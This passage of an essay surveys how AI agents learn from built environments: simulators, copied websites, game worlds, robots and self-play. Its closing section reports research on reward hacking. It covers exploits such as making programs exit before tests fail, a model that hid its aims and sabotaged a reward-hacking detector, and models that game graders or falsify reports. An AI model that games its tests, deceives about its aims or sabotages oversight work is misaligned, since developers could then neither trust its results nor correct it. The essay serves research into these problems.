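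Their analysis of how the agent improved also fits the idea that reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities. The agent mostly got better at using the passages it found, and relied more on strategies that the starting model already had. The searches gave it facts, but the training did not have to teach it how an unfamiliar world works.

### When "left" turns right

An environment that contradicts what people write is a clearer test, because a model that relies only on its training text will act wrongly there. Such experiments seem to be rare, but Carta and colleagues included one in an appendix. They swapped two commands, so that "turn left" turned the agent right and "turn right" turned it left. The model did worse than usual at the very beginning, then learned to walk to objects about as quickly as in the normal room.

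The model cannot have read that "turn left" means turning right. It learned this from what happened in the room, so reinforcement learning can teach a model at least a simple fact about an environment.

The experiment also shows a weakness of pass@k, which measures whether a model can reach a solution within k tries. In a small world, an agent can often do so without knowing what any command does. An agent that chooses commands at random walks to the right object 30% of the time, and swapping the two commands makes no difference to it because it ignores their wording. If all rooms were equally difficult, this agent would succeed at least once in 16 tries with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or 99.7%, so by pass@k the task was within reach all along.

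The model may have learned something quite shallow in the swapped room. The descriptions still used "left" in its normal sense, so a ball "2 steps left" was on the left. The model could succeed by treating the two commands as arbitrary labels and exchanging them. That would fit its failure with synonyms, where it also seemed to have learned about strings rather than meanings.

Even so, correcting a belief by other means can be difficult. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that models often fall back on stored knowledge when a question asks them to assume something different. Simple fine-tuning helped little and sometimes damaged the models' stored knowledge. In the swapped room, the model saw the result of each wrong turn and also lost reward for it, but we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

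### Learning from consequences without reward

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed the reward. They had the model propose some actions of its own at each point in an expert's demonstration of a task, then carried out those actions and recorded what happened. For example, entering a wrongly formatted date on a flight-booking page might produce an error message.

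In one version, which they call implicit world modelling, the model first learned to predict these results and then learned to imitate the expert. For a situation *s*, an action *a* and the resulting situation *s′*, the first stage minimises

$$L=-\sum_{(s,a,s')}\log p_\theta(s'\mid s,a)$$

This is next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but the text to be predicted describes how the environment responded to the model's own action. Sutton's complaint that pretraining shows a model what to say and not how the world will respond does not apply here.

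In the other version, called self-reflection, the model compared the results of its own actions with the result of the expert's action. It wrote an explanation of why the expert's action was better, then trained on the explanation and that action.

The researchers tried both versions on three models with three to eight billion weights in eight environments, and both did better than pure imitation in every case. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, predicting consequences raised the smallest model's success rate from 42% to 60%. In a travel-planning task, self-reflection raised the largest model's success rate from 17% to 32%. On WebArena-Lite, a harder test on websites, the best result was still below 9%. Both versions also helped in unfamiliar settings, where the largest model's score in one household simulation rose from 63% to 78%.

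One comparison suggests that the model needed to see what the alternative actions led to. Its success in WebShop fell from 47% to 25% after it trained on explanations of the expert's actions that it had written without seeing those consequences. When the consequences were included, success rose to 58%.

So interaction can improve an agent without any reward. But these agents also had demonstrations, which showed them what a successful attempt looks like. Observed consequences can teach an agent what its actions do, such as that a wrong date produces an error message, but it still needs a reward, a demonstration or an instruction to know which results to aim for and which to avoid.

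Reward still improved performance in the three environments where Zhang and colleagues used it afterwards. Models that had first learned from consequences generally finished ahead of those that had only imitated experts. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning, without demonstrations or practice in prediction, did worst and trained unstably. Similarly, Hermann and colleagues' agent, in its room of ladders and hairbrushes, did not benefit from reward until it also learned to make predictions. Neither experiment shows that the agent must choose the actions itself. To find out, researchers could train one model on the results of its own actions and another on recordings of the first model's actions.

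### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could extend the swapped-commands test into a more decisive experiment by building many small worlds and, after pretraining had ended, randomly choosing rules such as which command turns which way or which colour of key opens which door. The tasks would have to be long enough that blind trial and error almost never succeeds. The model would also need shorter practice tasks, where it could succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

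Before any training, the model should attempt the long tasks many times, both with and without written rules. If it can match the trained model without the rules by trying many times, training has only made it more reliable. If it succeeds only with the rules, it already had the necessary skill, and training taught it the facts about that world. If it fails even with the rules but the trained model succeeds, training has also taught it a skill.

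After training, the model should be tested on predicting the results of commands in rooms it has not visited, following reworded instructions and using the rules to reach a new goal. A model that completes the practised tasks but fails these tests has learned a routine. Training other copies in the same worlds by imitation, prediction alone and reward alone would show how much each method contributes.

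## Whether skills learned in built environments carry over to the real world

Developers usually want an agent that can do real tasks, such as booking flights or moving boxes, so they need to know how much of the skill it learns in a built environment carries over. The rules of an invented world help an agent elsewhere only if they hold there too. Where they don't, the agent needs to have learned how to discover new rules.

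The simulation-to-reality gap is easy to confuse with transfer. The gap is the difference between a trained policy's success in the simulator and its success in the real setting. Transfer is the improvement that training brings in the real setting. If S is a success rate, π₀ the policy before training and π₁ the policy after it,

$$\text{gap}=S_{\text{sim}}(\pi_1)-S_{\text{real}}(\pi_1),\qquad \text{transfer}=S_{\text{real}}(\pi_1)-S_{\text{real}}(\pi_0)$$

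Training in a built environment can be very useful even if the agent still performs much better there than in the real world. Suppose that training on a copied website raises an agent's success rate from 30% to 90% on the copy and from 30% to 60% on the live site. The agent's success rate is 30 points lower on the live site than on the copy, but it completes twice as many real tasks as it did before training.

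Environments stand in five different relations to the real thing, and each leaves room for different errors.

| Environment | Example | What can differ in real use |
|---|---|---|
| The real thing itself | A proof checker or compiler | Only what people wanted from the proof or program |
| A copy | A mock airline site | Whatever the builders left out |
| Another model's predictions | A language model that writes the next web page | Whatever that model predicts wrongly |
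| A game or generated 3D world | A survival game | Physics, controls and goals |
| The physical world | A robot arm in a laboratory | Other rooms, objects and robots |

### Proof checkers

AlphaProof trained with the same kind of formal checking that decides whether its finished proofs are valid. A proof that passes in training would also pass afterwards, so there is no simulation-to-reality gap. The checker could also verify every generated proof without a mathematician's help. The Olympiad, where AlphaProof performed at medal standard, tested whether its skill extended to new problems in the same environment.

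What the checker accepts can still differ from what people want. The Olympiad sets its problems in ordinary language, and for the 2024 contest people translated them into the formal language by hand. If a translation is wrong, a program can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. Compilers have the same limit, since code can compile and still do the wrong job. The checker also connects symbols only with other symbols, so it gives an agent excellent functional grounding in formal mathematics but would not help Harnad's learner connect symbols to things in the world.

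### Copies of websites and phones

*WebChoreArena* (2025) tests agents on tedious tasks on simulated websites. The paper also adds 70 chores for live sites and tests three models on both sets.

| Model | Simulated sites | Live sites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% | −16.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% | −12.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% | +2.3 points |

The two stronger models had success rates about a third lower on the live sites than on the simulated ones. GPT-4o did slightly better on the live sites, but its 5.7% success rate there represents only four successes in 70. The models ranked in the same order on both, but the simulated results overstated what the better ones could do on live sites. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, because the live tasks were not matched versions of the simulated ones.

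Many websites also block agents, so some failures on live sites have nothing to do with skill and can't be fixed by more training. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which measures how ready online shops are for agents, points out that a failed task on a live site may reflect a weakness of the agent, a restriction by the site or information missing from its pages.

Copies also tend to be too tidy. *WebForge* (2026) adds pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays to its generated websites because older test sites omit them. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) examines how Qwen 3.7 Plus, a model with little experience of real devices, fails on phones. It misread screens and got stuck on pop-ups. Some controls required it to swipe, check the new value and adjust the next swipe, but it kept swiping the same distance and overshot the target in both directions. The model may know what such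 a control is for, but it has not learned to adjust its swipes based on their effect, and it would not learn this from a copy that let it type in the value.

Even so, training on copies of websites can improve performance on the live sites, as it did for the model trained only on *WebHarbor*'s copies. *Fara-1.5* (2026) fine-tuned a nine-billion-weight model on examples of tasks generated on replicas of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub. This model did better on the four live sites than a control model trained only on a small amount of data from other sites. Some of what it learned on the replicas evidently carried over to the originals, although it also had more training data than the control. Because the model learned by imitation, the result supports training on copies more than it supports training with reward.

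Sometimes training in a built environment teaches little that could carry over to the real world. Training on the simulated phone apps of *MobileGym* (2026) raised the success rate on 256 test tasks in the same environment by 12.8 points. The gain was 21 to 25 points on the two easiest levels and 11 on the next, but less than one point on the 80 hardest tasks.

*MobileGym* also prepared a comparison on a real phone but had to drop eight of the 67 main tasks chosen for it. Three would have changed an account irreversibly, for example, and others needed invented meeting histories or messages that the phone could not reproduce. Such tasks are a good reason to build a simulator, but they also make the gap between the simulator and the phone harder to measure, because a fair comparison has to leave out the tasks on which the two differ most.

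### Environments that a language model predicts

Writing the code for a copy of a real environment takes work, and a language model can replace much of that code. The agent chooses an action, and a second model writes what would happen next. Chen, Zhao and colleagues built such a system, DreamGym, at Meta (*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, 2025).

DreamGym's second model, called the experience model, is a language model with eight billion weights. At each step it receives the task, everything that has happened so far and a few similar steps from a store of past experience. It reasons in writing about what the agent's action would do, then produces the next observation and the reward. If the agent tries something impossible, the model describes a failure and gives no reward. The agent earns a reward of 1 only when it completes the task. Observations are short lists of what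 is on a page, without the underlying web code, so the model has much less to predict.

The experience model also writes new tasks by varying old ones. To choose which tasks to vary, DreamGym runs several attempts at each and calculates the variance of the rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a share *p* of successes, this is

$$V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)^2=p(1-p)$$

The value is 0.25 if half the attempts succeed, 0.11 if one in eight succeeds, and 0 if all or none succeed. DreamGym therefore favours tasks on which GRPO has both successes and failures to learn from.

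Chen and colleagues tested three small models on WebShop, ALFWorld's household tasks, and WebArena-Lite's copied websites. The table gives the three models' average success rate when trained with GRPO.

| Where the agent trained | Its steps in the actual test environment | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test environment only | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
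| DreamGym, then test environment | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

Training in DreamGym's predicted version of WebShop worked almost as well as training in WebShop itself, but its predicted households were less successful substitutes. Adding a short period of training in the actual environment gave the best average on both tests and used a sixteenth of the usual steps there. On WebArena-Lite, the paper's text gives a success rate above 30% for DreamGym alone, but its results range from 9.1% to 14.5%. That comparison also somewhat favors DreamGym, because WebArena-Lite has no reliable way to reset its sites and is poorly suited to ordinary reinforcement learning.

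The zero in the table applies only to the agent. The experience model had already learned from steps recorded in these environments, and it needed about 10,000 of those steps before agents trained with it passed 50% on WebShop. The "real" environments are themselves a simulated shop, simulated households and copied websites. DreamGym provides good evidence that a model's predictions can replace much of the practice in a simulator, but the experiment doesn't test whether skills carry over to live websites or physical kitchens.

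In one comparison, removing the written reasoning lowered success on WebShop from 63.9% to 55.8%. Skills carried over between the two web environments. An agent that had practised in one did better in the second than agents that had learned the second by imitation. But performance fell sharply when agents moved from web tasks to household ones.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) extends the approach to seven kinds of environment, including search engines, phones and command lines. Its models learned from more than 10 million recorded sequences of actions and results. The Qwen team reports that training in predicted environments can improve an agent more than training in real ones alone.

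A predicted environment can have this advantage because developers can control it. They can tell the model to simulate a computer with only two gigabytes of free disk space, so a download succeeds but the installation then fails. They can also have a search return only part of the answer, so the agent has to keep looking. Real environments rarely produce such problems on demand. The most useful training environment may therefore be less typical than the real one, provided each problem unfolds as it would in reality. The big world hypothesis implies that the predictions will always leave something out, but they are still closer to what Javed wanted than a hand-built simulator is, because they come from recorded experience.

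### Game worlds and generated scenes

DeepMind's SIMA 2 learned to act in research environments and commercial games. It sees the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse, with no access to the game's internal data. In NYU's article, Togelius calls playing in real time from images alone "hard mode". A robot with a camera has a similar problem.

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent built from a small Gemini model. The model first learned to imitate recordings of people playing, some with added reasoning and dialogue, and then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check. Without this training, the small model succeeded at 3.2% of the program-scored tasks in the training worlds and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, so knowing a great deal about games from text and images gave the models very little ability to play them. After training, SIMA 2 came close to the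 scores of experienced human players.

SIMA 2 also played two games it had not trained on, ASKA and Minecraft. It beat its predecessor by more than 10 percentage points in each and completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories. People who had never played these games succeeded at only about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. ASKA is the better test of transfer, because Gemini's training data may have included far more about Minecraft. However, SIMA 2 differed from its predecessor in both its language model and its training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed to the improvement.

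DeepMind then placed SIMA 2 in scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates a realistic-looking world in response to the agent's controls. No program tracks the state of such a world, so another Gemini model watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, where one task was to find a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores rose on nearly all the practised tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom, in natural scenes where it had not practised.

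This shows transfer between places that look different, though mostly in navigation. Genie 3 generated both the cities and the countryside, so the test would not have revealed any error common to both. If objects in Genie 3 moved too easily, practice in one scene would prepare the agent well for the other but badly for a real forest.

Training in game worlds also made SIMA 2 worse at other tasks. Relative to the original Gemini model's scores, its scores were 15% lower on competition mathematics and about 20% lower on difficult science questions. The paper calls these reductions modest, but they are large enough to matter to a developer who wants one model both to act in game worlds and to answer such questions.

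DeepMind released a research preview of Genie 4 in October 2026. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, describe better physics and more natural human movement. The journalist 喻 (2026), in *谷歌发布新一代世界模型Genie 4，加强物理AI技术布局*, reports that its scenes stay consistent for about two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3's. In one demonstration, Gemini 4 Argon broke an instruction into steps and Genie 4 generated images of a humanoid robot carrying them out in a board game. The demonstration did not test whether a physical robot could do the same.

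Rivas, an engineer at DeepMind, told reporters that details and objects can still drift as a scene goes on. This is a more serious problem for training than for entertainment, because an agent that puts down a box and later finds it somewhere else may learn not to rely on where it left things.

### Robots

A robot trained in simulation has to cope with the simulator's errors in weight, friction or light. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) adds that real objects shift, clutter builds up and no two physical interactions are quite the same. World Labs, which builds models of 3D scenes, acquired the robotics company SceniX in July 2026. SceniX simulates a real robot and its surroundings, creates many variations of the simulation for training and testing, and then returns to the real robot.

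Varying the training environment helps because it keeps the policy from relying on accidental details. If friction differs from one simulated table to the next, a policy that works only at one value will earn little reward. The method fails if the real table's friction lies outside the simulated range, or if the table differs in a way that nobody thought to vary. The same reasoning applies to varying the seat maps on a copied airline site.

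VPP2, a model from the robotics company Robotera, predicts how a scene will change and derives its actions from that prediction. Robotera reports a 58.5% success rate on real ALOHA arms without further training for them, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde VPP2 de Robotera domine RoboDojo* (2026). VPP2 also leads RoboDojo, a test in simulation.

Measuring the simulation-to-reality gap requires testing the same policy on matched tasks in both settings, so a success rate on real arms is not enough. If VPP2 succeeded at 60% of the same tasks in simulation, the gap would be negligible, but if it succeeded at 95%, the gap would be very large. Whatever the size of the gap, a robot with a 58.5% chance of success at each task would complete five independent tasks in a row only about 7% of the time.

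### From poker to mathematics

The comparisons so far concern environments that resemble the place where the agent will work. Skills might also carry over between activities with almost nothing in common. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models on three simple games and then measuring their performance in mathematics and other subjects.

The games were tic-tac-toe, a very small form of poker called Kuhn Poker, and a negotiation over resources. One model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. At the end of each game, it received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The opponent improved along with it, as in earlier self-play programs.

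The two sides of a game may have unequal chances, so the trainer compared each result with the average for that game and that side:

$$A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p}$$

Here R is the reward of player *p* in game *G*, and *b* is a running average of that player's rewards. If the first player averages +0.3 in tic-tac-toe and the second −0.3, a win counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second. Without this correction, a model gradually stopped reasoning and wrote little more than its moves.

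The team compared self-play with imitation of 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The scores are averages over eight tests, six of them in mathematics.

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
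| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play had the best average for every model. Another control replaced the improving opponent with a fixed one. Training against random moves failed, which counts against the idea that any reward would have produced the gains. Against a fixed Gemini model, the win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but reasoning test scores improved less than with self-play. The model seems to have learned its opponent's weaknesses, much as Facebook's negotiating agents did with their fixed partner.

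Liu, Yu and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 look for patterns of reasoning in the trained model's games and mathematical solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. In poker, this means considering what happens if the player folds and what happens if the player calls. The model calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which makes sense because fewer mathematics problems call for it.

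This partly supports Yao's idea that rewarding useful thoughts in one environment can help in another. The hide-and-seek agents' long competition helped them much less on other tasks, even those with the same boxes. A language model can express a habit in words that apply to both a card game and an equation, while the agents' skills were tied to particular movements.

The experiment provides little evidence about learning new knowledge. The smaller Qwen model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, rose from 47.2% to 58.5%, but none of the games contains the facts tested. The model must have become better at using what it already knew or at answering in the required form.

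The differences between starting models support the same conclusion. The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two that developers had already tuned gained only 2.0 and 1.4. In a separate comparison on six games, the four-billion-parameter base model won 18.7% of the time against Gemini-2.0-Flash. Self-play raised this to 59.5%, but an ordinary tuned model won 57.6% of the time without self-play. Ordinary tuning may therefore provide much of what the base model learned from self-play.

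### How many environments are enough?

If agents could use skills only in the environments where they learned them, developers would need an environment for every program and workplace, which is why Patel saw the growing market for environments as a bad sign. A limited but varied set of environments may be enough if general habits carry over.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that more tasks in one environment cannot replace more environments. Training in a single environment E₀ improves the agent's expected result there, V(E₀). A developer who wants a general agent should instead aim to improve

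$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{E\sim p(E)}\left[V_\pi(E)\right]$$

which is the expected result over environments drawn from a distribution *p*. A thousand extra booking tasks on one airline site still leave the agent with one set of buttons and rules. The formula resembles Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but the developer chooses the weights. That makes it more practical, though somebody must still decide which environments represent the work that the agent will do.

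*Agent-World* (2026) measures the effect of adding environments. Its team trained agents to use tools, varying the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978, and tested them in four domains, including databases and airline service. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The largest improvements came between 10 and 500 environments, and the next 1,500 or so added less. The gains were uneven across domains, with about half of the overall gain coming from web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%.

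These results partly answer Patel. Agents did not need a separate environment for each test, but most of the benefit appeared only after they had trained in hundreds of environments. People seldom need that much practice to use a new tool. Variety helped in SPIRAL too. The model trained on all three games won 59.5% of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, compared with 52.9% for the best model trained on only one.

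Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) estimates that AI companies could reasonably spend a billion dollars on environments, enough for 10 million at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. The computing to train on one difficult software task might cost between $10 and $1,000, so it would be sensible to spend a similar amount on the environment. A $1,000 environment used in ten training runs adds only $100 to the cost of each.

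Redwood Research doubts that better environments will cause a sudden jump in AI progress. Companies were already improving their environments in 2024 and 2025, so the trend in AI progress over those years includes the benefits. A company that now moves much more of its effort into environments will take that effort from other work that was also producing gains. A jump would require environments to be a far better use of effort than the alternatives, and Redwood Research saw little public evidence for that.

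AI systems that build their own environments could change this calculation. Redwood Research expected them to help gradually, and guessed that they might need about three years before they could produce good new kinds of environment mostly by themselves. By June 2026, *Qwen-AgentWorld* could simulate about 4,000 environments for training agents. Its models learned from recordings of existing systems, so it does not yet build new kinds of environment independently, as Redwood Research had in mind. Simulation does make it easy to give agents more practice, but checking the results on live websites, phones and robots is still slow.

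## Whether training ties a model to the world or to its grader

Checking results in the real world is slow, so developers train agents mostly against graders that run quickly, such as tests for a computer program. These graders check only part of what their designers wanted. A model that passes the tests without doing the work gets the same reward as if it had done it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, describe this as reward hacking and cite developers' own reports that recent frontier models still do it.

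Reward hacking is a problem for grounding models through environments, because in reinforcement learning what happens in an environment changes the model's weights mainly through the reward. A model that learns to defeat the tests in a coding environment has excellent functional grounding in the tests but may have learned nothing about programming.

### How an exploit takes over

Suppose that a model is learning to repair faulty programs. When it works honestly, the tests pass 40% of the time. In 1% of its attempts it uses an exploit, such as making the program exit before any test can fail, and then the tests pass 95% of the time. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, each update multiplies the probability of each method by *e* to the power of its average reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If *p* is the share of attempts that use the exploit, its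 odds grow by the same factor at every update:

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}}=\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\;e^{0.95-0.40}=\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\;e^{0.55}$$

The factor is about 1.73.

| Updates | Attempts using the exploit | Attempts that pass the tests | Attempts that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 41% | 40% |
| 5 | 14% | 48% | 35% |
| 9 | 59% | 72% | 16% |
| 12 | 88% | 88% | 5% |

In nine updates, the pass rate rises from 41% to 72%, while the share of programs that the model really repairs falls by more than half. A developer who watches only the pass rate would miss this decline.

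The exploit spreads this fast because honest work so often fails. If honest work passed 90% of the time, the exploit would need 92 updates to reach half of all attempts. Exploits therefore have the greatest advantage on hard tasks, which developers now need to keep capable agents learning. But a model that never tries the exploit can't learn it from reward, just as an agent that clicks at random never learns to book a flight.

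*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports the same pattern in actual training runs, using deliberately flawed environments. Models often found and exploited the flaws, while their scores on standard performance measures sometimes stayed the same or improved. The exploits carried over to other tasks in "structured but limited ways". Other models also picked up the exploits when trained to imitate the models that used them, although in several cases the exploits persisted more in models that had learned them through reinforcement learning.

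### When cheating spreads beyond the tests

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence that a model that learns to cheat on programming tests can go on to do much worse things, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, in one version by training it on documents that described them. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs that they knew to be exploitable.

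The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on every test of wider misbehaviour, though it had not trained on any of them. It cooperated with malicious actors and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear well-behaved while hiding its real aims. They also had it work as a coding agent on the software for their study, where one task was to help detect reward hacking. It tried to sabotage that task in 12% of attempts.

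Further training on human feedback, using ordinary chat prompts, made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who had tested it only in chats would have thought the problem was solved.

Changing a line of the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable reduced the model's wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts. The tests, exploits and rewards stayed the same, but the new line changed what cheating meant in that setting.

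Anthropic's *The persona selection model* proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, real and fictional, much as an actor or author does, and that the assistant users talk to is one of them. If so, rewarding an action also makes the model more likely to simulate the kinds of characters who would take that action.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 1% of the characters a model might play are dishonest. A dishonest character cheats on 80% of tests and an honest one on 1%. After a single act of cheating, the probability that the character is dishonest rises from 1% to

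$$\frac{0.01\times 0.80}{0.01\times 0.80+0.99\times 0.01}\approx 45\%$$

If the instructions permit cheating, honest characters may cheat 80% of the time too. Cheating is then no evidence about the character, and the probability stays at 1%.

The experiment shows how much an environment's effect on a model depends on what the model has read. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents also exploited their environment, by surfing on boxes, but they had no concept of cheating that could link this with deceit or sabotage. A language model brings such links from its reading into every environment, including ones its developers would rather leave out. The experiment therefore supports the view that language comes first, although supporters of that view hoped language would have a more beneficial effect.

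MacDiarmid and colleagues chose exploitable environments and told the model how to exploit them, so the rates they report don't predict what an ordinary training run would produce. Giving a model permission to cheat limits what it learns about itself from cheating, but it still cheats, for example by writing a useless program that exits before its tests can fail.

A model's state before reinforcement learning can also affect which of several rewarded habits it learns. Geodesic, a research group that studies the state of models before heavy reinforcement learning, illustrates these "rich-get-richer" dynamics with a toy model. In the simplest policy-gradient update, the push towards a habit is proportional to how often the model already shows it. If an honest habit and a dishonest one earn the same reward, but the honest one starts out 20 times as common, it gets 20 times the push at first.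 Text that makes honest habits common before reinforcement learning could therefore have a lasting effect, as long as the dishonest habit doesn't earn more reward.

### Seeking whatever the grader rewards

A model can exploit a test out of habit. For example, it may have learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" without taking into account who checks the results. Reward-seeking means choosing actions because of what the model predicts its grader will reward. It is broader than exploiting tests, because it can also produce good behaviour when the grader rewards that.

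*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from a late-training version of an OpenAI model. The user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Such cases are easy to recognise only when the model writes down its reasoning. Otherwise, a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the task. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. The first copy's documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming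 language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers calculated

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Here *f* is the feature, such as using list comprehensions, and rate is how often it appears in the model's programs. G*f* means the grader prefers the feature, and D¬*f* means the developer prefers its opposite. If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap.

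If documents say only that graders like comprehensions, a model may start using them because the documents keep mentioning them, or because it concludes that users like them too. The documents therefore give two authorities opposite preferences, which are then swapped. Under this design, both explanations predict little or no gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run with no safety training. The gap between the grader and other authorities tended to grow during the run, while gaps between pairs of other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small. So the model had become more responsive to graders in particular, not just more obedient in general.

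The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report. The early version of the model behaved about the same whether the documents said that graders reward honesty or finishing the task at any cost, but the late version behaved very differently. A model could therefore score well on an honesty test just because it believed honesty was being graded.

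The researchers also tested their method on models with known tendencies. One open model, gpt-oss-120b, had an average gap of 33 points on comprehensions, and a version that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards had a gap of 86. The researchers trained other copies, each to flatter either users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right authority each time in a set of short programming tasks. These results are evidence that the measure doesn't only reflect the documents, although the gap isn't zero even for the unaltered model.

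However, the rising trend comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The effect did not appear, so reinforcement learning with such rewards evidently doesn't always produce reward-seeking. The two runs used different models and training, so the comparison can't show whether o3's result depended on the length of the run, flaws in its graders or something else.

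### Why a habit spreads

To predict when reward-seeking will appear, researchers have borrowed from evolutionary theory. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to track how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_i,z_i)}{\bar w}+\frac{\operatorname{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar w}$$

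In training, *zᵢ* is how strongly attempt *i* shows a trait, and *wᵢ* is the weight the update gives that attempt, which is larger for a higher reward. The first term measures selection and is positive if attempts with the trait tend to get higher rewards than attempts without it. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the trait itself as it passes from one version of the model to the next.

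In the example of the faulty programs, only selection matters. The covariance is small when almost no attempts use the exploit and greatest when half do, so the share of attempts that use it rises by about 13 percentage points in the first five updates and 45 in the next four.

A trait can spread because it covaries with success, even if it doesn't cause that success. If a model flatters the user in the same attempts that solve the problem, flattery can spread along with the solution. The paper tests the equation on a model learning school mathematics, using patterns in the model's internal activity as the traits. The equation described the changes in these patterns accurately, and patterns that initially correlated with correct answers tended to increase. But the initial correlation indicated only the direction of change, while its size and course varied from pattern to pattern.

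Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks the change in how often a model shows a trait into the separate training pressures behind it, so that researchers can measure each one. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

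A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a developer can run at most 1,000 updates. A local skill, such as knowing one airline's booking form, gains 0.1 in log-odds (the logarithm of its odds) from each update in its own environment and nothing from updates elsewhere. A general strategy gains only 0.005 from each update, but it does so in every environment.

| Environments | Updates in each | Gain for each local skill | Gain for the general strategy |
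|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |

A model trained in ten environments gets enough practice to master each one separately, but with a thousand it has almost no time to learn skills specific to each environment and relies mostly on a general strategy. A gain of 5 in log-odds is enough to raise the share of attempts that use a strategy from 1% to 60%.

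The same reasoning underlies the hope that variety in training improves grounding. Looking at the page before clicking and checking a result before reporting it are general strategies, so an agent trained on a thousand sites should rely on them more than one trained on ten. But the calculation gives no reason to expect training to favor these desirable strategies over reward-seeking, which is also general.

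Whether training favors an agent that tries to do what the user asked or one that tries to work out what is being checked probably depends on the graders. If every grader checks the real result, the first agent will earn as much reward as the second. If the graders have flaws, training in more varied environments may favor the second agent. When each environment has a different flaw, no single exploit works in all of them, so an agent gains more from learning to find out how each grader works. *Agent-World* reports scores that rise with the number of environments, but this is consistent with either strategy because the scores measure only whether the agent succeeded.

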